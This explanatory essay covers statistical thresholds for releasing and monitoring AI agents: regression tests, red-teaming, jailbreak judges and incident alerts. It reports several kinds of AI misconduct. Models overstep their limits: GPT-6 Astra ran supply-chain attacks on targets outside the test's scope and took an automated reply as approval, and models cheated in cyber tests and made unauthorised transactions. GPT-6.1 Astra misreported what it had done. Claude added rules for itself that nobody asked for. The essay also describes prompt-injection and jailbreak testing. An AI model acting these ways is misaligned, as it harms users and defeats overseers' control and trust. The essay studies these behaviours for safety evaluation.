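The retailer can base its margin on its staffing. The old version fails in 1,600 conversations a day, and the staff can rescue 2,000, so they can handle 400 more failures, which would raise the failure rate by two percentage points. The table compares four possible results with a two-point margin.

| Cases | Newly failing | Newly passing | Measured loss | Significant drop? | Upper limit on the loss | What to do |
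|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 25 | 2.0 points | Yes | 3.4 points | Hold the new version |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 points | No | 6.6 points | Test more cases |
| 1,000 | 36 | 34 | 0.2 points | No | 1.6 points | Accept |
| 5,000 | 190 | 150 | 0.8 points | Yes | 1.4 points | Accept, and record the loss |

In the last row, the new version is almost certainly worse, but not by enough to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a real example, using puzzles in English and Korean. Paired tests found a difference between the languages for four of the 12 models analysed, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the researchers' margin of ten. That margin suited their purpose but would be far too wide for the refund agent, whose failure rate could more than double before the increase exceeded ten points.

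A team has to set the margin before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the new version meets. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or the known noise of the test, rather than a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a two-point margin in advance and notes that this was the smallest its paired comparisons could support, since each had an uncertainty of about one point on either side. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a study of compressed coding models, used three points on 542 tasks and checked that any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points gave the same verdicts. A check like this takes little work and shows when a pass depends on the exact choice of margin.

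A narrow margin needs a large test, even if the new version is just as good as the old one. For an 80% chance of passing an equally good version, the approximate number of cases is:

- n = 6.2 × (share of cases whose result changes) / margin²

If 7% of results change, a two-point margin needs about 1,100 cases and a one-point margin about 4,300. The same formula gives the number of cases needed to detect a real loss, with the loss in place of the margin. A test set that contains groups of similar cases needs to be larger. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test that accounts for such groups, and suggests using it when a new model has advantages that the score doesn't capture, such as lower cost.

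Non-inferiority testing suits most of the retailer's changes. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions to make it cheaper to run is claiming only that it won't handle refunds noticeably worse.

### Many checks at once

The retailer probably won't look at just one score. It might compare the two versions on 20 measurements, such as success with exchanges, success with late deliveries and accuracy in French. If nothing has changed and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

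- 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

This assumes the checks are independent. The figure is somewhat lower if they overlap, but engineers will still spend a lot of time on faults that don't exist.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each of the 20 checks then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

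Both corrections make real losses harder to detect. With the Bonferroni limit, the refund agent's p-value of 1.2% no longer triggers an alarm. The chance of detecting a true two-point loss on 1,000 cases falls from 77% to about 34%. Corrections can also change the result of a non-inferiority test. In the study of compressed coding models, two model sizes had p-values of 5.1% after Holm's correction, so the test narrowly failed to show that their losses were within three points.

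For regression tests, it's often better to repeat the checks that raise an alarm, using fresh cases. If the agent hasn't changed, a check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm once, so it has only a 0.25% chance of raising one twice. Over 20 checks, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is just under 5%, the same as with Bonferroni, but the chance of detecting a real two-point loss is about 60%, compared with 34% under Bonferroni. The team has to write new cases only for the few checks that raised an alarm, although even that could be a lot of work for a small team.

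Kübler and colleagues instead combine many benchmarks into one verdict, using three methods. The first pools all the changed answers and works best when a loss is spread across the benchmarks. The second tests the benchmark that fell most and works best when the loss is concentrated in one. The third falls between the two. They flag a regression if any method raises an alarm, so limiting each method's chance of a false alarm to 5% keeps the overall chance to at most 15%. For one compressed model, the total score fell by only 0.11 points and the pooled test didn't detect a loss, but the test of the benchmark that fell most gave a p-value of 1.4%.

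### Important groups and old failures

A small overall loss can come from a large loss in one kind of case. Suppose 50 of the retailer's 1,000 cases involve damaged goods, and these 50 include 12 of the 45 new failures and no new passes. The success rate for damaged goods has fallen by 24 percentage points, while the overall rate has fallen by two. If the versions were equally good, the chance of all 12 changes being for the worse would be 1 in 4,096, so the test would detect this loss even with the Bonferroni limit.

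*CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which regression cases to run first, follows earlier researchers in recommending that regressions be checked by groups of related cases. A single case can fail by chance, and an overall average can hide a serious loss. Each group should contain cases that the system handles about equally well, so that a change in the group's results has a clear meaning.

The retailer should choose the important groups before testing and give each its own margin. It might accept a loss of four points on questions about delivery times but only one on refunds for damaged goods. Each group must also be large enough to trigger an alarm. Even with no new passes, that takes at least five new failures at the 5% level and at least nine under the Bonferroni limit for 20 checks.

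Failures the team has already fixed, such as the refund on someone else's order, need a stricter rule, and a single repeat should hold the release. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures a good start for testing a new agent, because changes early in development tend to have effects large enough for a small test to detect.

Random variation complicates zero tolerance too. If the agent passes each of 50 old cases 99% of the time, at least one will fail in about 40% of test runs. Some failures, such as an occasional clumsy apology, don't need to stop a release. A 1% chance of paying a fraudster does, and the retailer should probably block such refunds in code instead of relying on the model. One successful run is also poor evidence that a fault is fixed. If a case still fails one time in ten, the team would need about 30 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

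A list made up only of old failures can also make the agent overcorrect. Anthropic found that if developers test only whether an agent searches the web when it should, they may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. The retailer should therefore pair each fraudulent refund request with a similar honest one, so that an agent that refuses every refund fails.

### What Anthropic's tests missed

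Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of regressions that its tests missed. One, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three bugs that affected the systems running its language model, Claude, in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

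Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints at first looked like normal variation, so Anthropic did not investigate until late that month. The company had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault partway through a task may not change the final score.

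The routing bug shows how hard detection can be. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Even if every affected request had failed, the average score would have fallen by only 0.8 points. With the refund agent's rate of changes, the retailer would need nearly 7,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a loss that small. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

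The average also understated the effect on some users, because after one request went to the wrong server, a user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message. Grouping results by server or user could have revealed the pattern much sooner than a larger benchmark.

Afterwards, Anthropic built evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the live systems. A test on a separate server would have missed the routing bug, however many cases it contained. The company also added a check for unexpected characters. Specific checks like this are far more sensitive than a general quality score because they almost never flag normal output. English replies to English questions hardly ever contain Thai, so a single example is enough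 to start an investigation.

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the complaints of spring 2026 to three deliberate product changes. The tests failed in a different way for each.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss acceptable, but many users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7. More test cases wouldn't have helped, because the tests had already detected the loss and the mistake was accepting a loss of that size.

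On March 26, engineers introduced a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

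The third change was the instruction to write less, which had shown no sign of a regression in several weeks of testing. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The earlier tests had found no loss, but they hadn't shown that any loss was small. One bad result among many evaluations could have been a false alarm, but removing a line of instructions has so little downside that Anthropic was right to do it immediately.

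Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also promised to have more staff use the public version, and to put any change that might reduce the model's intelligence through a waiting period and a gradual release.

These controls haven't ended the complaints. In November 2026, Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* reported that an Anthropic executive, Edwin Arbus, attributed some problems with long projects to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude can add rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. A test made of short conversations would miss this, as it would miss the bug in idle sessions. The retailer could add a few cases that run to 30 turns or in which the customer comes back after an hour.

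### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

Sometimes a new version is better in some ways and worse in others. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it wouldn't release the new model.

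Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

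The model had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping before the work is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and continuing when a task "hits friction".

Giving up less often and exceeding authority more often may well be connected, because a model that continues more tasks has more chances to exceed its authority. Suppose an old model meets an obstacle in 100 tasks, gives up on 50, and exceeds its authority in five of the other 50. A new model gives up on only ten and exceeds its authority in nine of the other 90. Both models exceed their authority in 10% of the tasks they continue, but the overall rate rises from 5% to 9%. The rate among continued tasks would help engineers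 find the cause, but the release decision should depend on the overall rate, since every unauthorised action can do harm.

A weighted score could have allowed the reduction in laziness to offset the increase in deception. OpenAI didn't accept that tradeoff, which seems right. Users can see when a task is unfinished and ask the model to continue, but they may not notice when its account of the work is false. Withholding the model also inconvenienced users fairly little, since they could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business.

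OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and train the same base model further, rewarding the correct behaviour. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily solve it. The next candidate should therefore be tested on new cases as well as those GPT-6.1 Astra failed. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where an agent that exceeds its authority can also do damage.

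None of these accounts gives the scores, the number of tests or the size of the loss. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly or much more deceptive, or how confident OpenAI was that the difference was real. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

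### The last version or a fixed standard

It is unclear from Jain's explanations which comparison blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. The statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a fixed standard, while the interview describes a loss to GPT-6 Astra. Failing either comparison could have been enough to block the model, and a model can pass one while failing the other.

Comparing a model with the previous version is easier than setting an absolute limit. Nobody has a convincing figure for how often a model should be allowed to deceive its users, but a company can still establish that one model does it more often than another. However, the result depends on how good the previous version was. The sycophancy comparison was easy for GPT-5 to pass because its predecessor, GPT-4o, was so sycophantic. If the predecessor was unusually good, the company may reject a model that would have been safe enough.

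A fixed standard stays the same from one release to the next, but a version can be much worse than the previous one and still meet it. This could have happened with the marketing assistant's 80% standard.

The retailer should use both, and the table shows how to combine them.

| | Meets the fixed standard | Misses the fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the old version, within the margin | Release | Release only if it is better than a live version that also misses the standard, and treat the shortfall as a fault to fix |
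| Worse than the old version | Hold, and release only if a named person decides that other gains justify the loss | Don't release |

A simple rule gives the wrong answer in the top right-hand cell. Suppose customers' requests have become harder, and the live agent now succeeds only 87% of the time. A new version succeeds 89% of the time, still below the required 90%. If the retailer refuses to release it, customers stay with the worse agent. It makes more sense to release the new version and send more conversations to human staff until the agent reaches 90%.

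This exception shouldn't apply to hard limits. If both versions make too many unauthorised refunds, the retailer should take away the agent's power to issue refunds, even if the new version makes fewer.

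## Red-team thresholds

Suppose the latest version of the refund agent meets its launch and regression thresholds. Nearly all the test cases came from honest customers, so the retailer also hires red-teamers, who try to make the agent fail. In 1,000 conversations, they get it to issue 30 forbidden refunds.

That is a success rate of 3%, but it doesn't mean the agent will make 600 forbidden refunds in a day of 20,000 conversations. The testers were looking for weaknesses and reused any they found. An honest customer might never stumble on one. To estimate daily losses, the retailer would also need to know how many fraudsters will try and how persistent they are.

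Comparisons between versions need similar care. For GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of hostile prompts from automated attackers told to get past earlier models' refusals. Astra refused more often than those models, but the comparison favoured it because the attackers had designed the prompts to work on its predecessors. OpenAI warns that the predecessors' scores don't represent real traffic. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

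A red-team threshold therefore has to describe the attack as well as the result. The retailer's might look like this:

| Element | The retailer's choice |
|---|---|
| Skill | Ten testers with experience of fraud or of attacking chatbots |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, plus a copy of the agent's instructions |
| Time | 40 hours each |
| Attempts | Up to 100 conversations each |
| Forbidden result | The database records a refund that the rules forbid |
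| Threshold | No tester succeeds |

If all ten testers fail, the retailer has ten independent results rather than 1,000, because each tester's conversations build on one another. The chance that another tester like them would succeed could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, all ten would fail 5% of the time. Lowering the upper limit from 26% to 5% would take 59 testers, all unsuccessful. Automated attackers are cheaper, but 59 copies of the same program would probably all miss the same things.

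### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts, with p now standing for the attacker's chance of success on each one:

- 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that figure below 5%, the retailer would need to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 60,000 attempts without a success.

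An average chance per attempt can hide very different risks. Suppose the testers try to obtain many kinds of forbidden refund, and the average is again 0.1%, but half the kinds are impossible to obtain and the other half succeed 0.2% of the time. An attacker who picks one kind at random and keeps trying it now succeeds 43% of the time within 1,000 attempts, instead of 63%, and 50% of the time within 10,000 attempts, instead of almost 100%. These lower figures are reassuring only if attackers can't tell which refunds are vulnerable. An attacker who can tell will succeed 86% of the time within 1,000 attempts. Testers should therefore report results for each target as well as the average.

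The formula also ignores learning. A person who studies each refusal and changes approach will probably do better than it predicts.

Attackers can benefit from repeating a request, even if they learn nothing from earlier attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to a version of Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. In the baseline test, none of three automated judges counted any answer as harmful. When the researchers sent each request 100 times in the same words, at the default randomness setting, a language model judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

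Some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and scores 100 answers per request, it will report a success for 63% of requests even when the model never fails. A team that allows many attempts needs a very accurate judge, or people to check the reported successes.

### Predicting rare failures

Few teams can test as many requests as a popular product receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to address this by estimating the probability of a bad answer to each test request, even when it is too small to show up in a single try. It then predicts the highest such probability in a much larger set of requests.

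Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 requests does so once in 1,000 tries. If the trend continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will do so once in 100 tries. A team that tried each of the 1,000 requests once would probably see no failures and have no warning of that higher rate.

In one experiment on dangerous instructions, researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 1,000 to 10,000 others. The forecasts were noisy but could flag risks that a standard evaluation would miss. An alternative method that assumed a log-normal distribution didn't have enough data because many of the probabilities were too small to measure by repeated sampling.

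The test and deployment requests in this experiment came from the same pool of 10,000. That is a reasonable model of ordinary users, whose requests tomorrow will resemble today's, but a much weaker model of attackers, who look for requests unlike the ones in the test. The retailer could use such a forecast to decide how closely to monitor its agent, but it would still need people to red-team the agent.

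### Deciding what counts as a success

Nguyen and colleagues also show how much a success rate depends on the judge. They tried eight types of attack on three small open models and scored the results with three judges. The simplest counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that considered whether an answer was specific and convincing.

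For one type of attack, the success rates were 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely restated the request. Those 31 answers contained no refusal, but they were useless to an attacker.

For another type of attack, the third judge reported a success rate of 37.3% while the classifier reported zero, so the third judge isn't always the strictest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that finding each judge's mistakes would require independent labels for individual answers. Their study is small, and they don't claim that the differences are statistically significant, but a gap of 93 points is hard to attribute to chance.

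The retailer can check its database for forbidden refunds, but deciding whether an answer would help someone build a weapon takes judgment. A threshold for that kind of harm should name the judge, define what counts as a useful answer, and require experts to read a sample of the answers the judge marked harmless.

### Four forms of threshold

A red-team threshold can limit how often attacks succeed, how easily an expert finds a serious failure, which known faults remain, or how much harm gets past the combined defences.

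| Form | Example for the refund agent | What meeting it can establish | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum success rate | Attackers obtain at most 1% of the forbidden refunds they try for, within 15 attempts each | The agent resists this set of attacks with this number of attempts | Use old attacks, few attempts or a lenient judge |
| Expert effort | No expert obtains a large refund in under 40 hours | A first success would be expensive for an attacker like the testers | Hire weaker testers or restrict their access |
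| No serious finding left open | No known way to obtain a refund above $100 | The team has dealt with the serious faults that testers reported | Search less, or give findings a lower grade |
| Sufficient safeguards | Fraud costs less than $1,000 a day even if a trick spreads | All the defences together keep a particular harm within its limit | Leave out awkward scenarios, or overestimate how well the defences back each other up |

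#### Success rates

A maximum attack success rate is the easiest red-team threshold to apply to successive versions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, tried 1,810 prompt injections (hostile instructions placed in material that an agent reads while working) on Astra. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

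Two different models could produce the 8.5% figure. One fails on about 0.6% of attempts in every scenario, while the other fails on every attempt in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest. With 1,000 attempts instead of 15, attackers would almost always defeat the first model, but their success rate against the second would still be 8.5%. OpenAI reports results for one, ten and 15 attempts, which helps distinguish these cases. A rate that stops rising with more attempts suggests a few very weak scenarios, which engineers can repair individually.

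In OpenAI's own automated tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of single queries, up from 96.23%. If every query carried the same risk, an attacker would still succeed 3% of the time within 15 attempts and 88% of the time within 1,000. For its tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI uses a stricter rule and passes the model only if it resists every attempt in the attacker's budget.

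A team that can choose the number of attempts after testing can strongly influence the result. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, the first attack method led the second by 32 percentage points. After the researchers changed the number of attempts and how the first method arranged them, the first method trailed by 50 points. Giving each method the same number of attempts isn't necessarily fair either, because some methods use far more computation per attempt.

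#### Expert effort

Almost any system will fail if attackers have long enough, so another approach is to measure how long they need. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* provides the best-known figure, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between one generation of models and the next, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The experts could still find some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

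The average effort needed to break a system is hard to calculate because some testers never succeed. Suppose five experts each have 20 hours. Two succeed, after six and 14 hours, and three find nothing. The successful experts took ten hours on average, but the whole team spent 80 hours on two successes, or 40 hours for each. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the fastest of 20 such attackers will need only about two hours. A system with many attackers therefore needs a much higher effort threshold than one with few.

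Expert hours measure only the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak the first time. After someone publishes it, other people can use it with almost no effort. New tools can also make discovery easier. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A threshold of 40 expert hours therefore provides little assurance if a program can do the same work overnight.

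AI models are also becoming capable of attacking ordinary computer systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, in 15.4 hours and for $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the cost of attacking a real company could be very different. Effort thresholds should still probably include money as well as expert hours, and teams should repeat the test when a better attacking model appears.

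The retailer could discourage a team from hiring weak testers by having the same testers attack an older version with known faults. If they need three days to find what earlier testers found in an hour, their failure to find faults in the new version isn't very reassuring.

#### Open findings

Under a severity-based threshold, testers grade each fault they find, and the team can't release the system while any fault above a certain grade remains open. The retailer might tolerate an attack that makes its agent rude but not one that produces a refund above $100. One serious fault blocks the release even if the attack rarely succeeded in testing, which makes sense when the attack method can spread to other users.

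This form depends heavily on how hard people searched. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report faults, can attract far more people than the company could employ. But a month without reports may only mean that the rewards were too low or that the best attackers were busy elsewhere. The company usually doesn't know how many hours people spent without finding anything, so it can't easily turn a lack of reports into a success rate or a measure of effort.

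Two independent teams' findings can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team finds 12 serious faults and the second finds 10, including six of the first team's 12. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 10 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. This is usually an underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

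The person who wants to release the system shouldn't also decide how serious the findings are, because it is tempting to call a fault moderate when only severe faults would block the release. Engineers can also close a finding by blocking the exact words in the tester's report, so testers should try variations before they agree that it is fixed. OpenAI checks each model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which shows whether repairs have lasted. For Astra, it also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, which can reveal faults that nobody has reported.

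#### Sufficient safeguards

None of the first three forms directly limits harm. A sufficiency threshold starts from a threat scenario and is met when all the safeguards together keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI uses this form for High-capability models, which it doesn't deploy until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends the type and level of safeguards, and senior management approves or rejects the recommendation. The company also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes might undermine that reasoning. A new automated attack would be one such change.

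When developers put red-team results into such an argument, they can easily confuse the share of requests blocked with the share of attackers stopped. In the earlier hospital example, safeguards stopped nine in ten criminal groups that seriously attempted an attack. If each group makes ten independent requests, the safeguards would have to block about 99% of requests to achieve that. If they blocked only 90%, 65% of the groups would get at least one request through.

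Developers also have to consider whether several defences will fail together. Suppose 20% of criminal groups can gain access to a restricted model, 30% can get past its refusals, and 10% can avoid its monitoring. If these abilities are independent, 0.6% of groups can do all three. But a group that is good at one is probably good at the others. In the worst case, all of the 10% that can avoid monitoring can also do the other two. Testing each defence separately can't distinguish these possibilities, so some red-teamers have to attack the complete system.

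Tests of single layers still help show which layer needs work. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra deliberately left out the classifiers and other protections that surround the model in public use. Those results probably understate how well the whole product resists jailbreaks, but OpenAI would need a separate test to show by how much.

A sufficiency argument is the most relevant kind for a dangerous model, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check because what counts as sufficient is a judgement. Before seeing the results, the developer should write down the scenarios, the highest acceptable attack success rate for each, and its assumptions about attackers.

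### Attacks that nobody requested

Testers sometimes find harmful behaviour that no attacker has asked for. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks and gave the model security tests in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against a target outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did the same in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

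Nobody was trying to trick Astra into attacking these targets, so the result measures the model's own conduct rather than its resistance to an attacker. The tests of the simulated company network measured capability, because AISI had asked the models to take control of it.

| Property | Who wants the harmful result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: taking over a hardened network | The testers, who request it | Failed every time | Succeeded in every completed run |
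| Conduct: attacking software outside the agreed scope | Nobody | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Resistance: following planted hostile instructions | An attacker | 27.0% within 15 attempts | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

Astra was harder to misdirect than Sol but more likely to carry out a supply-chain attack without being asked. Better defences against hostile users therefore may not stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative.

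Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

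The percentages also depend partly on the model's ability. They don't count failed attempts at a supply-chain attack, so a weaker model can look better behaved than it is. However, AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so its greater skill probably isn't the whole explanation. A threshold for conduct should count serious attempts as well as successes.

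OpenAI's own conduct tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In the simulated security evaluation, Sol attacked surrounding systems and Astra never did. In tests of how models respond to barriers such as access restrictions, Sol looked for a way around them 64% of the time and Astra 19%. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as much better behaved while leaving out independent findings that appeared in the system card.

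Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may stay within one kind of boundary and cross another. Training may also have corrected the behaviour only in situations like the ones OpenAI expected. In either case, a developer should set a separate limit for each scenario and hold the release if the model exceeds any limit.

The 29.2% is the attack rate in this scenario, not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. AISI chose the scenario partly based on earlier incidents, and the public version of Astra has safeguards designed to block this activity. AISI didn't measure what share of attacks those safeguards would stop, but if it were 99%, about 0.3% of runs in this scenario would still end in an attack. AISI also warned that monitoring and isolation could become less reliable as models improve. It considered the main limitation to be that Astra might have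 noticed the simulation and behaved differently.

Other results suggest the problem extends beyond Astra and beyond simulations. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Mythos 5 later pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during an AISI evaluation in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers.

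The retailer needs a conduct threshold too, since its agent might issue a refund that nobody requested just to close a difficult ticket. It could usefully copy OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, which contain ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but always leave a safe way to finish the task. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, Sol's rate fell to 7.4% and Astra's to 4.3%. These tests are deliberately difficult, so the retailer's agent would probably do better in normal conversations. But a written policy evidently can't enforce a hard limit on refunds, so the retailer still needs controls outside the model.

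## Incident thresholds: when a live signal raises an alarm

Once the refund agent is live, some failures that the tests missed will affect real customers. The retailer needs to notice them and get the right person to act. An incident threshold is the event or signal that requires the retailer to respond.

A signal usually passes through several stages before it raises an alarm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the stages for ChatGPT conversations that may involve violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They send a small number of cases for deeper investigation, and OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Each stage has its own threshold, and a case that falls below any of them goes no further.

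Some events, such as a $5,000 refund to a stranger, need a response the first time they happen. But the agent normally fails in 1,600 conversations a day, so the retailer should respond to ordinary failures only when their rate rises.

Requiring a response to every event can create a lot of work. A single case of apparent child sexual abuse is serious enough to trigger a report. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 such reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day.

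### Rare failures and false alerts

Suppose two of the agent's 20,000 daily conversations are serious failures, such as giving a customer's address to someone else. The retailer has a language model read every transcript. This detector catches 90% of the serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. On an average day, it produces:

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alerts
- 19,998 × 0.01 = about 200 false alerts

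The detector classifies 99% of conversations correctly, but its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is below 1%. Harmless conversations outnumber serious failures by 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about 100 false alerts for every serious failure.

A detector that caught every serious failure would add only 0.2 true alerts a day. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% would help much more. It would leave about two false alerts a day and make nearly half of all alerts real. But the retailer may have to make the detector less sensitive to reach that rate. If the detector then caught only half of the serious failures, it would miss one a day.

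The same arithmetic makes rare failures hard to count. A small adjustment that lowered the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.9% would remove 20 alerts a day, ten times the number of real failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives a similar warning about its estimates of how many conversations show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

### What a second review adds

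The usual remedy is to have a person check each alert. Suppose the retailer's reviewers confirm 90% of the real failures and mistakenly confirm 2% of the false alerts. Each day they would pass about 1.6 real failures and four false alerts to an engineer, so more than a quarter of the cases the engineer sees would be real.

Human review takes nearly 17 hours of work a day at five minutes per alert. It also delays the response, and the two stages together miss 19% of real failures instead of 10%. Reviewers who see about 110 false alerts for each real one may stop reading carefully. A second language model is cheaper and avoids that problem, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

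Reviewing alerts doesn't reveal what the detector missed. If staff also read 200 unflagged conversations a day, chosen at random, they would find a missed serious failure about once every 500 days. The retailer would learn more by adding simulated failures to the stream and counting how many reach an engineer.

A case can also stop at human review because the threshold there is too high. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent activity, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others before alerting police, and had found no credible or imminent planning. In February 2026, the person behind the account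 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible. They now allow for a user who poses an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. The company also discovered that the attacker had a second account, but only after the police named the attacker.

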